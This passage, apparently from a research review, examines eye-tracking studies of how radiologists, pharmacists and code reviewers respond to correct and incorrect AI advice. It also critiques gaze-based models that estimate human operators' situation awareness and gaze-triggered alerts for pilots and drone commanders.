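Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspicious areas, and then again without boxes at least two weeks later. The radiologists believed that an AI system had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had arranged them so that 96 of the 120 images with a lesion had a box on the lesion (80% sensitivity) and 48 of the 60 healthy images had no box (80% specificity). The other 12 healthy images had a false box.

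The researchers analysed gaze mainly on the 96 images with a correct box. With the boxes visible, the radiologists' gaze reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as a "find fast, verify thoroughly" pattern.

Some of the extra time may come from the order of the sessions, because all three radiologists read with the boxes first and could have become quicker with practice. The coverage measure can also overstate how much of the lungs they examined, because it counts every part the gaze path crossed, including parts the eye only jumped over during a saccade. A radiologist who kept glancing back at the box could have raised this measure without examining more of the lungs.

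The accuracy results show a problem that these averages hide. The published percentages imply the following numbers of detected lesions:

| | Boxed lesions (96), boxes shown | Boxed lesions (96), no boxes | Unboxed lesions (24), boxes shown | Unboxed lesions (24), no boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 80 | 67 | 17 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 | 95 | 79 | 2 | 16 |
| Radiologist 3 | 82 | 61 | 13 | 11 |

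All three radiologists found more of the boxed lesions when they could see the boxes. Radiologists 1 and 3 also found slightly more of the unboxed lesions, but Radiologist 2 found 2 with the boxes and 16 without. Radiologist 2 also judged 10 of the 12 healthy images with a false box to be diseased, compared with 5 without the boxes. This radiologist's overall sensitivity hardly changed, at 81% with the boxes and 79% without, because the gains on boxed lesions offset the losses on the others.

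The main gaze analysis did not reveal the problem either. On correctly boxed images, Radiologist 2's median coverage of the lungs rose from 47% to 53% when the boxes were visible, and median reading time rose from 4.4 to 5.2 seconds, which suggests slightly more careful reading. Radiologist 2 was the fastest reader and covered the least of the lungs in both sessions. That might be a better warning sign, but three readers are too few to tell.

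### Mammograms

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study of mammograms (breast X-rays). Twelve radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
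| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI support looked at less of the breast and longer at the lesions. The area under the curve also rose, meaning that the radiologists were more likely to rate a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The researchers concluded that the search had become more efficient.

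Unlike with Matsumoto's radiologists, these radiologists' gaze did not reach the lesions sooner. The captions in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) mention a period before the radiologists activated the AI's markers. They may have found many lesions during that period, whereas Matsumoto's boxes were visible from the start.

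Gommers says in the press release that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. She acknowledges that wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. Even if the AI is wrong no more often than radiologists are, they may not notice when it is, and a cancer it misses may get the same low score as healthy tissue.

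Cancer was also far more common in this study than in screening. Its prevalence in North American screening is about 0.4%, according to an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People miss more targets when targets are rare, so radiologists may search differently in their daily work.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) deliberately included many AI mistakes in their test set. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The AI failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

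Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found 10 without AI but only five or six with it (median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%). Everyone read without AI first, so practice should have improved the second reading.

False marks did not have the same effect, since median specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. Some of the marks came with low scores, which readers may have taken as a sign that the tissue was probably healthy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Without the AI, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it, but with the AI only two did. The marks still seemed to slow readers down. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four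 or more, though images with many marks may also be harder to read.

Gaze changed much less than accuracy. When the AI missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, about 6% fewer than the 0.47 they made without AI. Both rates are far below the usual three or four per second. At about half a second each, these fixations fill only a quarter of the reading time, so the researchers probably excluded many others.

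*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib's team as attributing the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". This may be right, but the fixation rate for a whole image cannot establish it. Readers could have failed to look at the unmarked cancers, or looked at them and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. Kundel and Nodine's method could distinguish between these explanations.

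The team also found that correct AI output did not change how readers fixated. This is puzzling because readers cannot tell in advance whether a missing mark means a healthy breast or a cancer that the AI missed, so if missing marks make people search less, they should do so in both cases. But only six of the 60 cases were healthy breasts that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to reveal a small change in gaze.

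### Text, pills and code

People seem to handle wrong advice better when they can compare it directly with the evidence. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, asked 54 people to judge 12 claims as true or false from written evidence. Four claims came with correct AI advice, four with incorrect advice and four with none. Participants looked at the evidence less when the advice was correct than when it was incorrect or absent.

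Participants were right 82% of the time with incorrect advice, 77% with correct advice and 78% with none, and the differences were not significant. They looked less in response to correct advice, but still usually rejected incorrect advice. The experiment may have encouraged checking, because the researchers asked participants after each trial with advice whether the AI had been correct.

Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict from gaze whether a person's answer was right. Most of the models were about 79% accurate, but always predicting a right answer would have been equally accurate, because participants were right about 79% of the time. The researchers took the models' accuracy as evidence that gaze carries robust information about correctness, but the area under the curve for the models trained on all the trials was between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

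In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Lester, 2025), pharmacists also looked longer at the original images when the AI's advice was wrong. The 30 participants compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images while a webcam tracked their gaze. The AI's panels received 19% to 26% of their fixations, but they fixated the photograph of the pills no less often than they did without AI. The extra time on the images when the advice was wrong may mean that they noticed the conflict and checked again, or that they were struggling to resolve it. Lester reported their decisions in a separate paper.

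In both studies, the extra looking implies that people had begun to notice that the advice did not fit. When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, a radiologist has no such conflict to notice, because the AI has not pointed to any particular spot. Similarly, Foroughi's participants, who used older automation, overlooked its misses more often than its false alarms.

Software developers now face a similar task when they review code written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as LLM-generated and showed them unlabelled to other participants.

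Participants fixated longer on the labelled code. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line section, but there was little difference on very short sections. Saccade length did not change. Shorter saccades suggest line-by-line reading, so the researchers took this to mean that participants read both kinds of code equally thoroughly. Most participants (20 of 32) said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way.

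The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. The extra time may therefore come from comparing the two as well as from suspicion of the LLM. It is also unclear whether the extra time was useful, because the researchers chose not to score whether participants found the faults planted in the files.

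Tang and colleagues come closer to linking gaze with errors. According to Khojah and colleagues, developers in that study who knew that code came from an LLM searched more and moved their gaze between code and comments more often. *GazeCopilot* (2025) adds that developers who did not know were more likely to overlook logic flaws, and calls this automation bias. That label doesn't fit well, since people can't defer to an AI system that they don't know is involved. These developers may just have reviewed the code less carefully.

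AI summaries in search engines raise the same issue, where the linked pages are the raw data. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, found that searchers engaged significantly more with AI-generated content than with ordinary links. This could save time when the summary is right, but measuring attention to the summary isn't enough to show whether people would catch a mistake in it.

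### Is less searching efficient or overreliant?

Searching less is efficient if people still catch the AI's mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes, based on whether the advice is correct and whether the person follows or overrides it.

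Average agreement with an AI system cannot distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 images and two radiologists each agree with it on 80. One rejects the 20 wrong judgments and gets every image right. The other rejects 20 correct judgments, accepts all 20 wrong ones and gets only 60 images right. Researchers can see the difference only if they separately analyse the images that the AI got wrong.

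Even then, relying on the AI can pay off overall. With the boxes, Radiologist 2 in Matsumoto's study found an extra 16 of the 96 boxed lesions, a gain of 16.7 percentage points, but lost 14 of the 24 unboxed ones, a drop of 58.3 points. If an AI system marks a share s of all lesions, the radiologist finds more lesions with it only if

16.7 × s > 58.3 × (1 − s)

This is true when s is above about 78%. Matsumoto's boxes marked 80% of the lesions, just enough for a small gain. If they had marked 70% and the radiologist had behaved the same way, overall sensitivity would have fallen from 79% to about 72%. It was therefore reasonable for the radiologist to rely on the AI to increase the total number of lesions found, but doing so left almost no protection against the AI's misses. If an update made the system less sensitive, patients could be worse off than with no AI.

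Testing for this requires the AI to make enough mistakes, but its mistakes are rare in practice. If 0.4% of women have cancer, a group of 10,000 would include about 40 with cancer, and an AI system that missed 10% of cancers would miss four. Researchers therefore add difficult cases, but readers who see too many mistakes may stop relying on the AI. In Taib's study, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases.

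One solution is to show readers correct AI suggestions first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received 10 correct suggestions about mammograms, followed by 40 that included 12 wrong ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Researchers could add eye tracking to this design.

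The timing of the advice also affects what a study can measure. In the 2024 paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 19 intensive-care doctors for a prescription before and after they saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation. Comparing the two prescriptions shows whether the advice changed a good decision into a bad one. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also collected a decision in more than one step. But people who decide first have to search the evidence before they see the advice, so this method can hide the reduction in search that worries radiologists. To measure that reduction, researchers need to show the advice from the start, have the same people read the same images without it, and vary which reading comes first.

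They should then look at gaze on the lesions that the AI failed to mark. Compared with unaided reading, the results could point to different explanations:

| Search outside the marks | Unmarked lesions found | Gaze on the missed lesions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | As many | No increase in misses | More efficient search |
| Less | Fewer | Mostly not fixated | Stopped searching too soon |
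| About the same | Fewer | Mostly fixated | Took the missing mark as a sign of health, or looked without seeing |

Searching for longer would help in the second case but probably not in the third, where the radiologist's gaze had already reached the lesion.

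## Can software estimate awareness from gaze while the work goes on?

In most studies, researchers analysed gaze after the task was over. If software could estimate awareness from gaze while people worked, nobody would have to freeze the task to ask them questions. In the laboratory, several models now make such estimates better than chance. Many of their published scores probably overstate how well they would work on a new operator. A model can also score well by detecting something other than awareness.

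### The general recipe

Researchers choose a window of time, such as the 30 seconds before a freeze probe, and reduce the gaze recorded in it to numbers called features. These may include dwell times, fixation counts and pupil size. The operator's answers to the probe provide an awareness score, called the label. Researchers then use a learning algorithm to fit a model to many pairs of features and labels, so that it can estimate the score from the features.

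The researchers then test the rule on data they did not use for training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

If y is the actual score, ŷ the estimate, ȳ the average score and N the number of cases, two common measures of success are

RMSE = √(Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ N)

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

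RMSE is the typical size of a model's errors. Q² compares those errors with the errors from always guessing the average. Q² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and below 0 for a worse one.

### Drivers who rebuild the traffic

In *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021) modelled drivers who have to take over from an automated car. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 32 people, mainly engineering students, watched 33 clips of traffic on a monitor (the abstract swaps the two numbers). Each clip lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed five or six vehicles on a three-lane road. In 16 clips, one vehicle braked hard and the participant had to choose how to avoid it.

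Participants also rebuilt each scene from memory once the road was no longer visible, which is similar to a freeze probe. The label was the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for the number of vehicles they placed, the vehicles' positions and their speeds relative to the participant's car.

The model consisted of boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person fixated the mirror more than five times, and gives an estimate at the end of each branch. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left:

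new estimate = old estimate + correction from the next tree

With the nine most useful gaze features, the model reached an RMSE of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.72 between estimated and actual scores in ten-fold cross-validation.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. A random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, had almost the same error (0.123) but a correlation of only 0.41. The results for the random forest and the simpler models imply that the awareness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.135, which is also the RMSE of always guessing the average. For the boosted trees, this gives

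Q² ≈ 1 − (0.121 ÷ 0.135)² ≈ 0.20

The model therefore removed about a fifth of the squared error, whereas a correlation of 0.72 would correspond to a reduction of about half. Both figures could be right if the estimates rose and fell with the real scores but were badly scaled. A system that relied on the estimates would still be subject to the larger error.

Adding information other than gaze reduced the RMSE to 0.108. But some of that information, such as how long participants took to decide and how difficult they found the rebuilding, was available only after the clip, too late for a real-time system. Zhou and colleagues did not report a model without gaze, so we can't tell how much gaze improved the estimates beyond what the other information provided.

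### Which features drove the estimates?

A model made of many decision trees is too complicated to understand by reading it, so Zhou's group used SHAP values, which divide each estimate among the features that produced it. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the estimate when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The method is based on Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on how to share a payoff fairly among cooperating players.

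Suppose a model estimates an awareness score of 0.71 when it has no information about a person. The estimate is 0.75 with only the number of mirror fixations, 0.69 with only the number of road fixations, and 0.74 with both. The mirror count raises the estimate by 0.04 if it is added first and by 0.05 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.045. The road count lowers the estimate by 0.02 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is −0.015. The two values add up to 0.03, which is the full rise from 0.71 to 0.74.

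In one real case, the starting estimate was 0.711. Seven fixations on the rear-view mirror raised it by about 0.04, and 26 on the road lowered it by about 0.02. With the other features included, the final estimate was 0.727, close to the actual score of 0.747.

Rear-view mirror fixations were the most important gaze feature overall. Estimated awareness rose with the number of mirror fixations, up to about 11 fixations. It fell as road fixations increased, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to people having less time for the mirrors. This is plausible because participants had to rebuild the positions of vehicles behind them as well as those ahead. But a driver about to hit a braking car needs to look at the road. The label gave no extra weight to the dangerous vehicle and was only weakly to moderately associated with choosing the right manoeuvre. The mirror's importance may therefore reflect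 the rebuilding task more than what a driver needs to know to take over safely.

The paper also reports correlations of 0.75 for mirror fixations and −0.74 for road fixations. These are correlations between each fixation count and its own SHAP value, so they show how consistently the model used the count, not how closely the count was related to awareness.

Clip length may explain part of the effect of mirror fixations. It was the most important feature in the full model, mainly because people learned little from one-second clips. The gaze-only model did not include clip length, but fixation counts partly reveal it, since nobody can fixate a mirror seven times in one second. Clip length can't be the whole explanation, because longer clips also allow more road fixations, and those lowered the estimate. Testing the gaze-only model separately on clips of equal length would show how much of its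 success depends on clip length.

### How much does gaze add to other signals?

*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) compared gaze with five other signals. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) Thirty-one people wore eye-tracking glasses and sensors that measured the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), blood oxygen in the brain (using an optical sensor), heart activity, breathing and skin conductance.

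For 24 minutes, participants watched dials, managed fuel, answered radio messages and took over steering when an autopilot failed. The task stopped 12 times for 18 yes-or-no questions, six on each level of awareness. The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and averaged each score with those from the stops before and after it. This produced 300 usable labels. They then built linear models and measured Q² with five-fold cross-validation:

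| Signals | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Gaze and EEG | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| All six, combined by weighting | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Adding gaze to EEG raised the Q² for total awareness from 0.37 to 0.48, but it made almost no difference at level 2 and slightly lowered Q² at level 3. EEG and gaze together predicted total awareness better than all six signals did, so differences of this size may be partly noise. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed one signal at a time from a single model that could use all six. Only removing EEG made its estimates of total awareness significantly worse. Gaze evidently carried useful information, but the other signals could largely replace it.

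The gaze features covered pupil size, blinks, fixation duration and how often people looked back at places they had already viewed, but not which part of the display they looked at. The model therefore had no direct information about whether someone had looked at the fuel tank that a question was about. It may have detected a more general state, such as being busy or alert. The researchers had varied the number of events and the reward for correct answers to produce a range of awareness scores, and both could also affect the pupils. That might explain why these features predicted level 3 better than level 1 (perception), which should depend most on looking at the right information.

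Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals contain information about awareness but may not yet predict it well enough for real-time use.

### Does the model work on new people?

Smith's group included data from every participant in each of the five parts, so the model was tested on people whose other trials it had mostly trained on. Zhou's group do not say that they kept participants separate. A model tested on people it trained on can do well just by recognising them, as with pilots who have distinctive scanning patterns.

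This shortcut could account for much of a model's apparent accuracy. If half the variation in awareness scores comes from stable differences between people, a model that identifies each person and always predicts their average score would reach a Q² of about 0.5 without detecting any lapse of attention. The model would have no average to use for a new person.

Smith's labels also overlap, which creates another problem. Each label averages the scores from a trial and the trials just before and after it, so neighbouring labels share two of their three scores. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can use this overlap to predict the test label when a person's signals also change slowly from one trial to the next.

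The researchers checked their method against chance by shuffling the awareness scores among the trials 50 times and rebuilding the models each time. None of the shuffled versions did as well as the real ones, so the signals were related to the scores. But shuffling also breaks the link between each person and their usual score, so a model that only identified people would have passed the same check. Smith's group used tests on left-out participants to discard unsuitable models during training, but the scores in the table do not come from such a test.

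In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested their model only on new people. Participants performed chest compressions on a mannequin while an augmented-reality headset showed the depth and speed of their compressions over the real scene. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. The researchers stopped the trial once the participant reacted, or after five seconds without a reaction, and asked the participant what had happened and what they planned to do. They labelled awareness as good if the answers were correct or sensible and the plan matched the participant's behaviour.

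They had usable data from 30 people, with 36 trials labelled good and 24 poor. They had planned a third incident, the arrival of a virtual ambulance, but left it out because only one of the 36 people originally recruited tried to locate the ambulance. Most thought the siren meant the trial was over.

Before the incident, people with good awareness made longer and faster saccades and spent a smaller share of their fixation time on the virtual display. The model used seven-second windows from the 21 seconds before the incident, so it could not rely on people looking at the blood. It represented each window as a network of fixations, linked if they were consecutive or close together. It correctly classified 83% of windows from new people, compared with 76% for logistic regression, a much simpler method, and 58% for always answering "good".

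This is better evidence than a high score on people the model had already seen. But after accounting for incident type and trial order, differences between people explained 51% of the remaining variation in the labels, so the model may have learned to distinguish people who generally look around from people who don't. That would be useful for deciding whom to train, but an operator's awareness can change from minute to minute, and two trials per person are too few to show whether the estimate would change with it.

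The model's warnings would also be less reliable where poor awareness is rare. The model found about 85% of the windows with poor awareness, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. If awareness were poor in only 50 of 1,000 windows, the model would correctly flag about 42 and wrongly flag about 150, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

Li, Ng and colleagues also tested their model on new people in *Recognising situation awareness associated with different workloads using EEG and eye-tracking features* (2023), an air traffic control study that combined gaze with EEG. They left one participant at a time out of the training data, and the model correctly classified awareness as high or low in 76.1% of cases. Accuracy was 82.7% for recognising low awareness combined with high workload. Both scores are for gaze and EEG together, so they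 do not show how much gaze contributed.

The signals that accompanied low awareness differed between normal and high workload. A model trained on quiet traffic may therefore fail in busy traffic, when controllers would need it most.

### What else could the model be detecting?

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, reported a much higher score for predicting awareness. They studied six instructors and 30 trainees who controlled a simulated airport through screens. Each person worked through ten scenarios and answered two questions in each, such as how many aircraft were on a certain taxiway. Accuracy made up 70% of the awareness score and speed made up 30%. Boosted trees using gaze and heart activity explained 78% of the variation in these scores.

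That is surprisingly high, since the researchers labeled each recording using the nearest question, and no model can predict the luck in a single answer. The paper describes ten-fold cross-validation but does not say whether the researchers kept each person's data in the same fold. The instructors had about 9,000 hours of experience and the trainees about 500, so identifying the person could have helped the model a great deal.

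Identifying the scenario could also have helped the model. Some scenarios had 7 aircraft and others 14, and in some an aircraft broke down on the taxiway. In the model, more visits to the flight plan, the runway or the parking stands lowered the estimated awareness. Pan and colleagues suggest that controllers with poor awareness looked around without a clear goal. But busy traffic would also make controllers look around more and make questions about the traffic harder to answer, so the model could predict lower scores just by detecting more traffic. Yiu and colleagues similarly found more fixations in the tasks on which people scored worse.

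It is also unclear how much adding gaze to heart activity improved the model's estimates. The model's six most important features all came from gaze, but the researchers did not report results for either signal alone.

The relationship between a gaze feature and awareness can reverse from one task to another. Longer saccades went with higher estimated awareness for Pan's controllers and with good awareness among Qu's participants, but they lowered the estimate for Zhou's drivers. Looking far across the scene helps someone who has to notice blood at the edge of their view, but it may indicate inefficient search in someone trying to memorise six cars. A model trained on one of these tasks could easily misjudge awareness in the other.

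A model will learn the flaws in its labels, even if it passes every test on new people and new scenarios. The air traffic control study sorted participants' performance into clusters and treated these as high and low awareness, but performance can also fall because a task is harder. *Using EEG and eye-tracking as indicators to investigate situation awareness variation*, a related study of 28 participants, also used behaviour as a stand-in for awareness. *Situation Awareness Recognition Using EEG and Eye-Tracking data*, by Suganthan, Sourina and colleagues, used a modified Stroop test to produce different states of awareness. In the usual version, people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. A model trained on this kind of test may learn to detect mental conflict rather than whether someone has lost track of a situation.

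Software can also rate how well a person scans the instruments, and that rating can serve as a sign of awareness. Scielzo, Wilson and Larson (2019), in *Towards the Development of an Automated, Real-Time, Objective Measure of Situation Awareness*, mention a model whose ratings of pilots' gaze matched those of experienced instructors in 93% of trials. Their own study used instructors' ratings to find out what such a model could achieve. Among 37 people who flew a simulated fighter interception, the ratings correlated at 0.48 with SAGAT scores. Ratings from software that matched the instructors perfectly would therefore explain only about 23% of the variation in those scores.

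Expertise could account for some of that link, because the group ranged from fighter pilots to people who had never flown. The ratings also correlated with performance (0.76), but the instructors could not give a scan the top rating if the pilot overshot the target. The scan rating therefore partly measured performance, and software trained on it would have the same flaw.

Work from 2026 has not solved these problems. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) presents a model of awareness in nuclear control rooms that agreed closely with traditional measures, but according to the paper, the small dataset may have led the model to fit peculiarities of the training data. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), a review of 34 articles, concludes that current monitoring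 systems do not reliably distinguish a controller who has too little to do from one who has too much.

Researchers could test for some of these shortcuts by training a second model without gaze data, using only the scenario, the amount of traffic, the trial number and the operator's experience. If it estimated awareness in new people as well as the gaze model did, there would be little reason to track gaze. If adding gaze data improved its estimates, the improvement would show how much gaze contributes beyond what an employer already knows about the person and the task.

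## Does it help to alert or train operators according to where they look?

Software cannot yet reliably estimate an operator's overall awareness, but an alert can rely on a simpler check of whether the operator has looked at a value since it changed. In experiments, such alerts have shortened some of the longest delays before people looked at a change. It is less certain that they improve performance, because the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the alerts from that of practice.

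### How a gaze-based alert works

Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, describe a complete control loop. For each value that matters, such as altitude, the software repeats four steps:

1. Read the current value from the aircraft's systems.
2. Retrieve the value that the display showed when the pilot last fixated it.
3. Calculate the difference, on the assumption that the pilot still believes the old value.
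4. Sound an alert if the difference is large and stays large for a set time.

The third step produces a score called awareness deviation:

AD = 1 − e^(−|d| ÷ c)

Here d is the difference between the two values, and c is what the designer considers a large difference for that task. The score is 0 if the value is the same as at the last look, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows. The alert threshold is 0.6, which the score reaches when d is about 92% of c.

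Suppose a pilot last looked at the altitude when it was 5,000 feet, and a gust has since lifted the aircraft to 5,250. Schwerd and Schulte set c to 200 feet for altitude, so the score is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 0.71. If the score stays above 0.6 for two seconds, a computer voice says "altitude". One look at the altitude resets the score to 0, even if the aircraft is still 250 feet too high, because the software then counts the new altitude as known to the pilot.

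Unlike dwell time or entropy, this score accounts for what has changed. A pilot can ignore the altitude for minutes without an alert, as long as it stays the same. An earlier cockpit system by Lounis and colleagues (2020) compared pilots' dwell times with a database of standard gaze behaviour and did not consider the aircraft's state. According to Schwerd and Schulte, that system's voice alerts redirected pilots' attention but did not improve their performance, and false alarms lowered pilots' ratings of it.

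A similar loop could support an operator using a decision aid. In the engine example, it could check whether the pilot had looked at the oil pressure before shutting the engine down. The software would only need to identify which readings were relevant to the fire message. If it could also detect that those readings contradicted the message, designers could have it correct the message instead.

### Ten pilots in a simulated jet

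Schwerd and Schulte tested their alerts with ten pilots, half of them professionals. The pilots flew without an autopilot for half an hour at a time. They had to follow a route and hold an assigned altitude and speed, while gusts disturbed their altitude or speed three or four times a minute. They also had to respond to messages and two system warnings. Everyone flew first without alerts and then with them, and the researchers did not explain how the alerts worked.

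In the flights without alerts, pilots with higher awareness deviation also flew less accurately, with correlations of 0.88 for altitude, 0.75 for speed and 0.65 for the route. This is weaker support for the measure than it seems, because awareness deviation depends on how much a value changes as well as on how often the pilot looks at it. A pilot who struggles to hold a steady altitude will get a higher score than a steadier pilot who looks just as often.

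With alerts, speed errors fell significantly. Altitude errors also fell and route errors rose, but neither change was significant. The researchers also measured how long pilots took to look at the relevant area after each change:

| Change | Mean without alerts | Mean with alerts | Standard deviation without alerts | Standard deviation with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s | 0.83 s | 1.04 s | 0.75 s |
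| Speed | 1.25 s | 1.09 s | 1.56 s | 1.19 s |
| Route | 1.01 s | 1.70 s | 1.84 s | 2.74 s |
| System warning | 3.96 s | 1.23 s | 11.86 s | 0.94 s |
| Message | 7.93 s | 3.18 s | 22.49 s | 3.45 s |

Pilots usually looked before an alert could have sounded, so the alerts could shorten only the longer delays. The spread of delays narrowed significantly for altitude and speed. With only 20 system warnings in each condition, the large drop for those warnings may come from a single event. The figures without alerts are about what we would see if pilots had overlooked one warning for nearly a minute and looked at the other 19 within a second or two. Preventing such a lapse would be valuable, but we can't tell from one case how often the alerts would do so.

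A first look also doesn't prove that the pilot took the information in. Everyone flew with the alerts second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge this, and also that comparing the alerts with no support at all was somewhat unfair. A better comparison would be an ordinary alarm that sounds whenever the altitude leaves its limits, wherever the pilot is looking. Gaze tracking would be worth adding if it spared pilots alarms about changes they had already noticed.

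Most pilots found the alerts helpful but gave them low ratings for trust. Some complained of alerts when their flight parameters were within limits. This happened because the software checked only whether a value had changed since the pilot last looked at it, not whether anything was wrong.

Unnecessary alerts were a particular problem for the route. The paper's formula for positions suggests that the software measured how far the aircraft had flown since the pilot last looked at the map. If so, a pilot flying exactly on course at 300 knots would get an alert after about 21 seconds without looking at the map. Schwerd and Schulte recommend longer delays for predictable changes, which the pilot probably already knows about. They also observed that the alerts increased stress in pilots who were already very busy.

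### Cues that most people did not notice

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested silent visual cues with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missile threats to a convoy. An eye tracker at the main map display recorded where the student looked. The display highlighted an event, such as the enemy destroying a drone, only if the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds. The cue was a message, a colour change or a flashing box.

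Each student did one mission with cues and one without, and the researchers varied which came first. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. On average, students scored higher with the cues (p = 0.013). But the improvement was clear only among students who had the cues in their second mission (p < 0.001). Those who had the cues first scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.77).

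Practice could produce this pattern. If the cues add A points and the practice from one mission adds P, students who get the cues second should score A + P higher with them, and students who get them first should score A − P higher. A difference near zero among those who get the cues first would mean that A and P are about equal, so the cues would help about as much as one mission's practice.

That calculation assumes that both groups learned equally from their first mission. Students who started without cues may have learned more because they had to find everything themselves. If so, the cues may have added little or nothing. Jei and colleagues also think the cues may mainly help people who already know the task. They recommend repeating the experiment with a separate group for each condition.

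In interviews, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Some remembered the messages and found them useful, including one who might otherwise have reassigned drones late. Jei and colleagues consider the cues unobtrusive and suggest that information the students didn't consciously notice may still have influenced their decisions. Students may also have read the messages without realising they were a special feature.

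The gaze data give little sign that the cues drew students' eyes. Students spent a median of 4.7 seconds looking at the message area with cues and 6.1 seconds without, but the difference was not significant. They were also no faster to make their first decision after an interruption when they had the cues.

Students did spend less time looking at the bar that showed the convoy's health when they had cues, a median of 13 seconds compared with 19 without. The researchers suggest that students kept checking the bar in the missions without cues because the convoy lost health more often. If so, looking at the bar for longer was a sign that the mission was going badly.

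### Training pilots to monitor

Airlines are increasingly interested in using eye tracking to train pilots. The study that produced Zaal's gaze data mainly tested monitoring training, but the training did not tell pilots where to look. *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) reports the full results.

Between two simulator sessions, each of the 19 first officers had an hour of individual training that presented monitoring as thinking ahead of the aircraft. The pilots practised working out what they most needed to know, finding the evidence, comparing it with what they expected and deciding whether to act. They also practised telling the other pilot what they had found.

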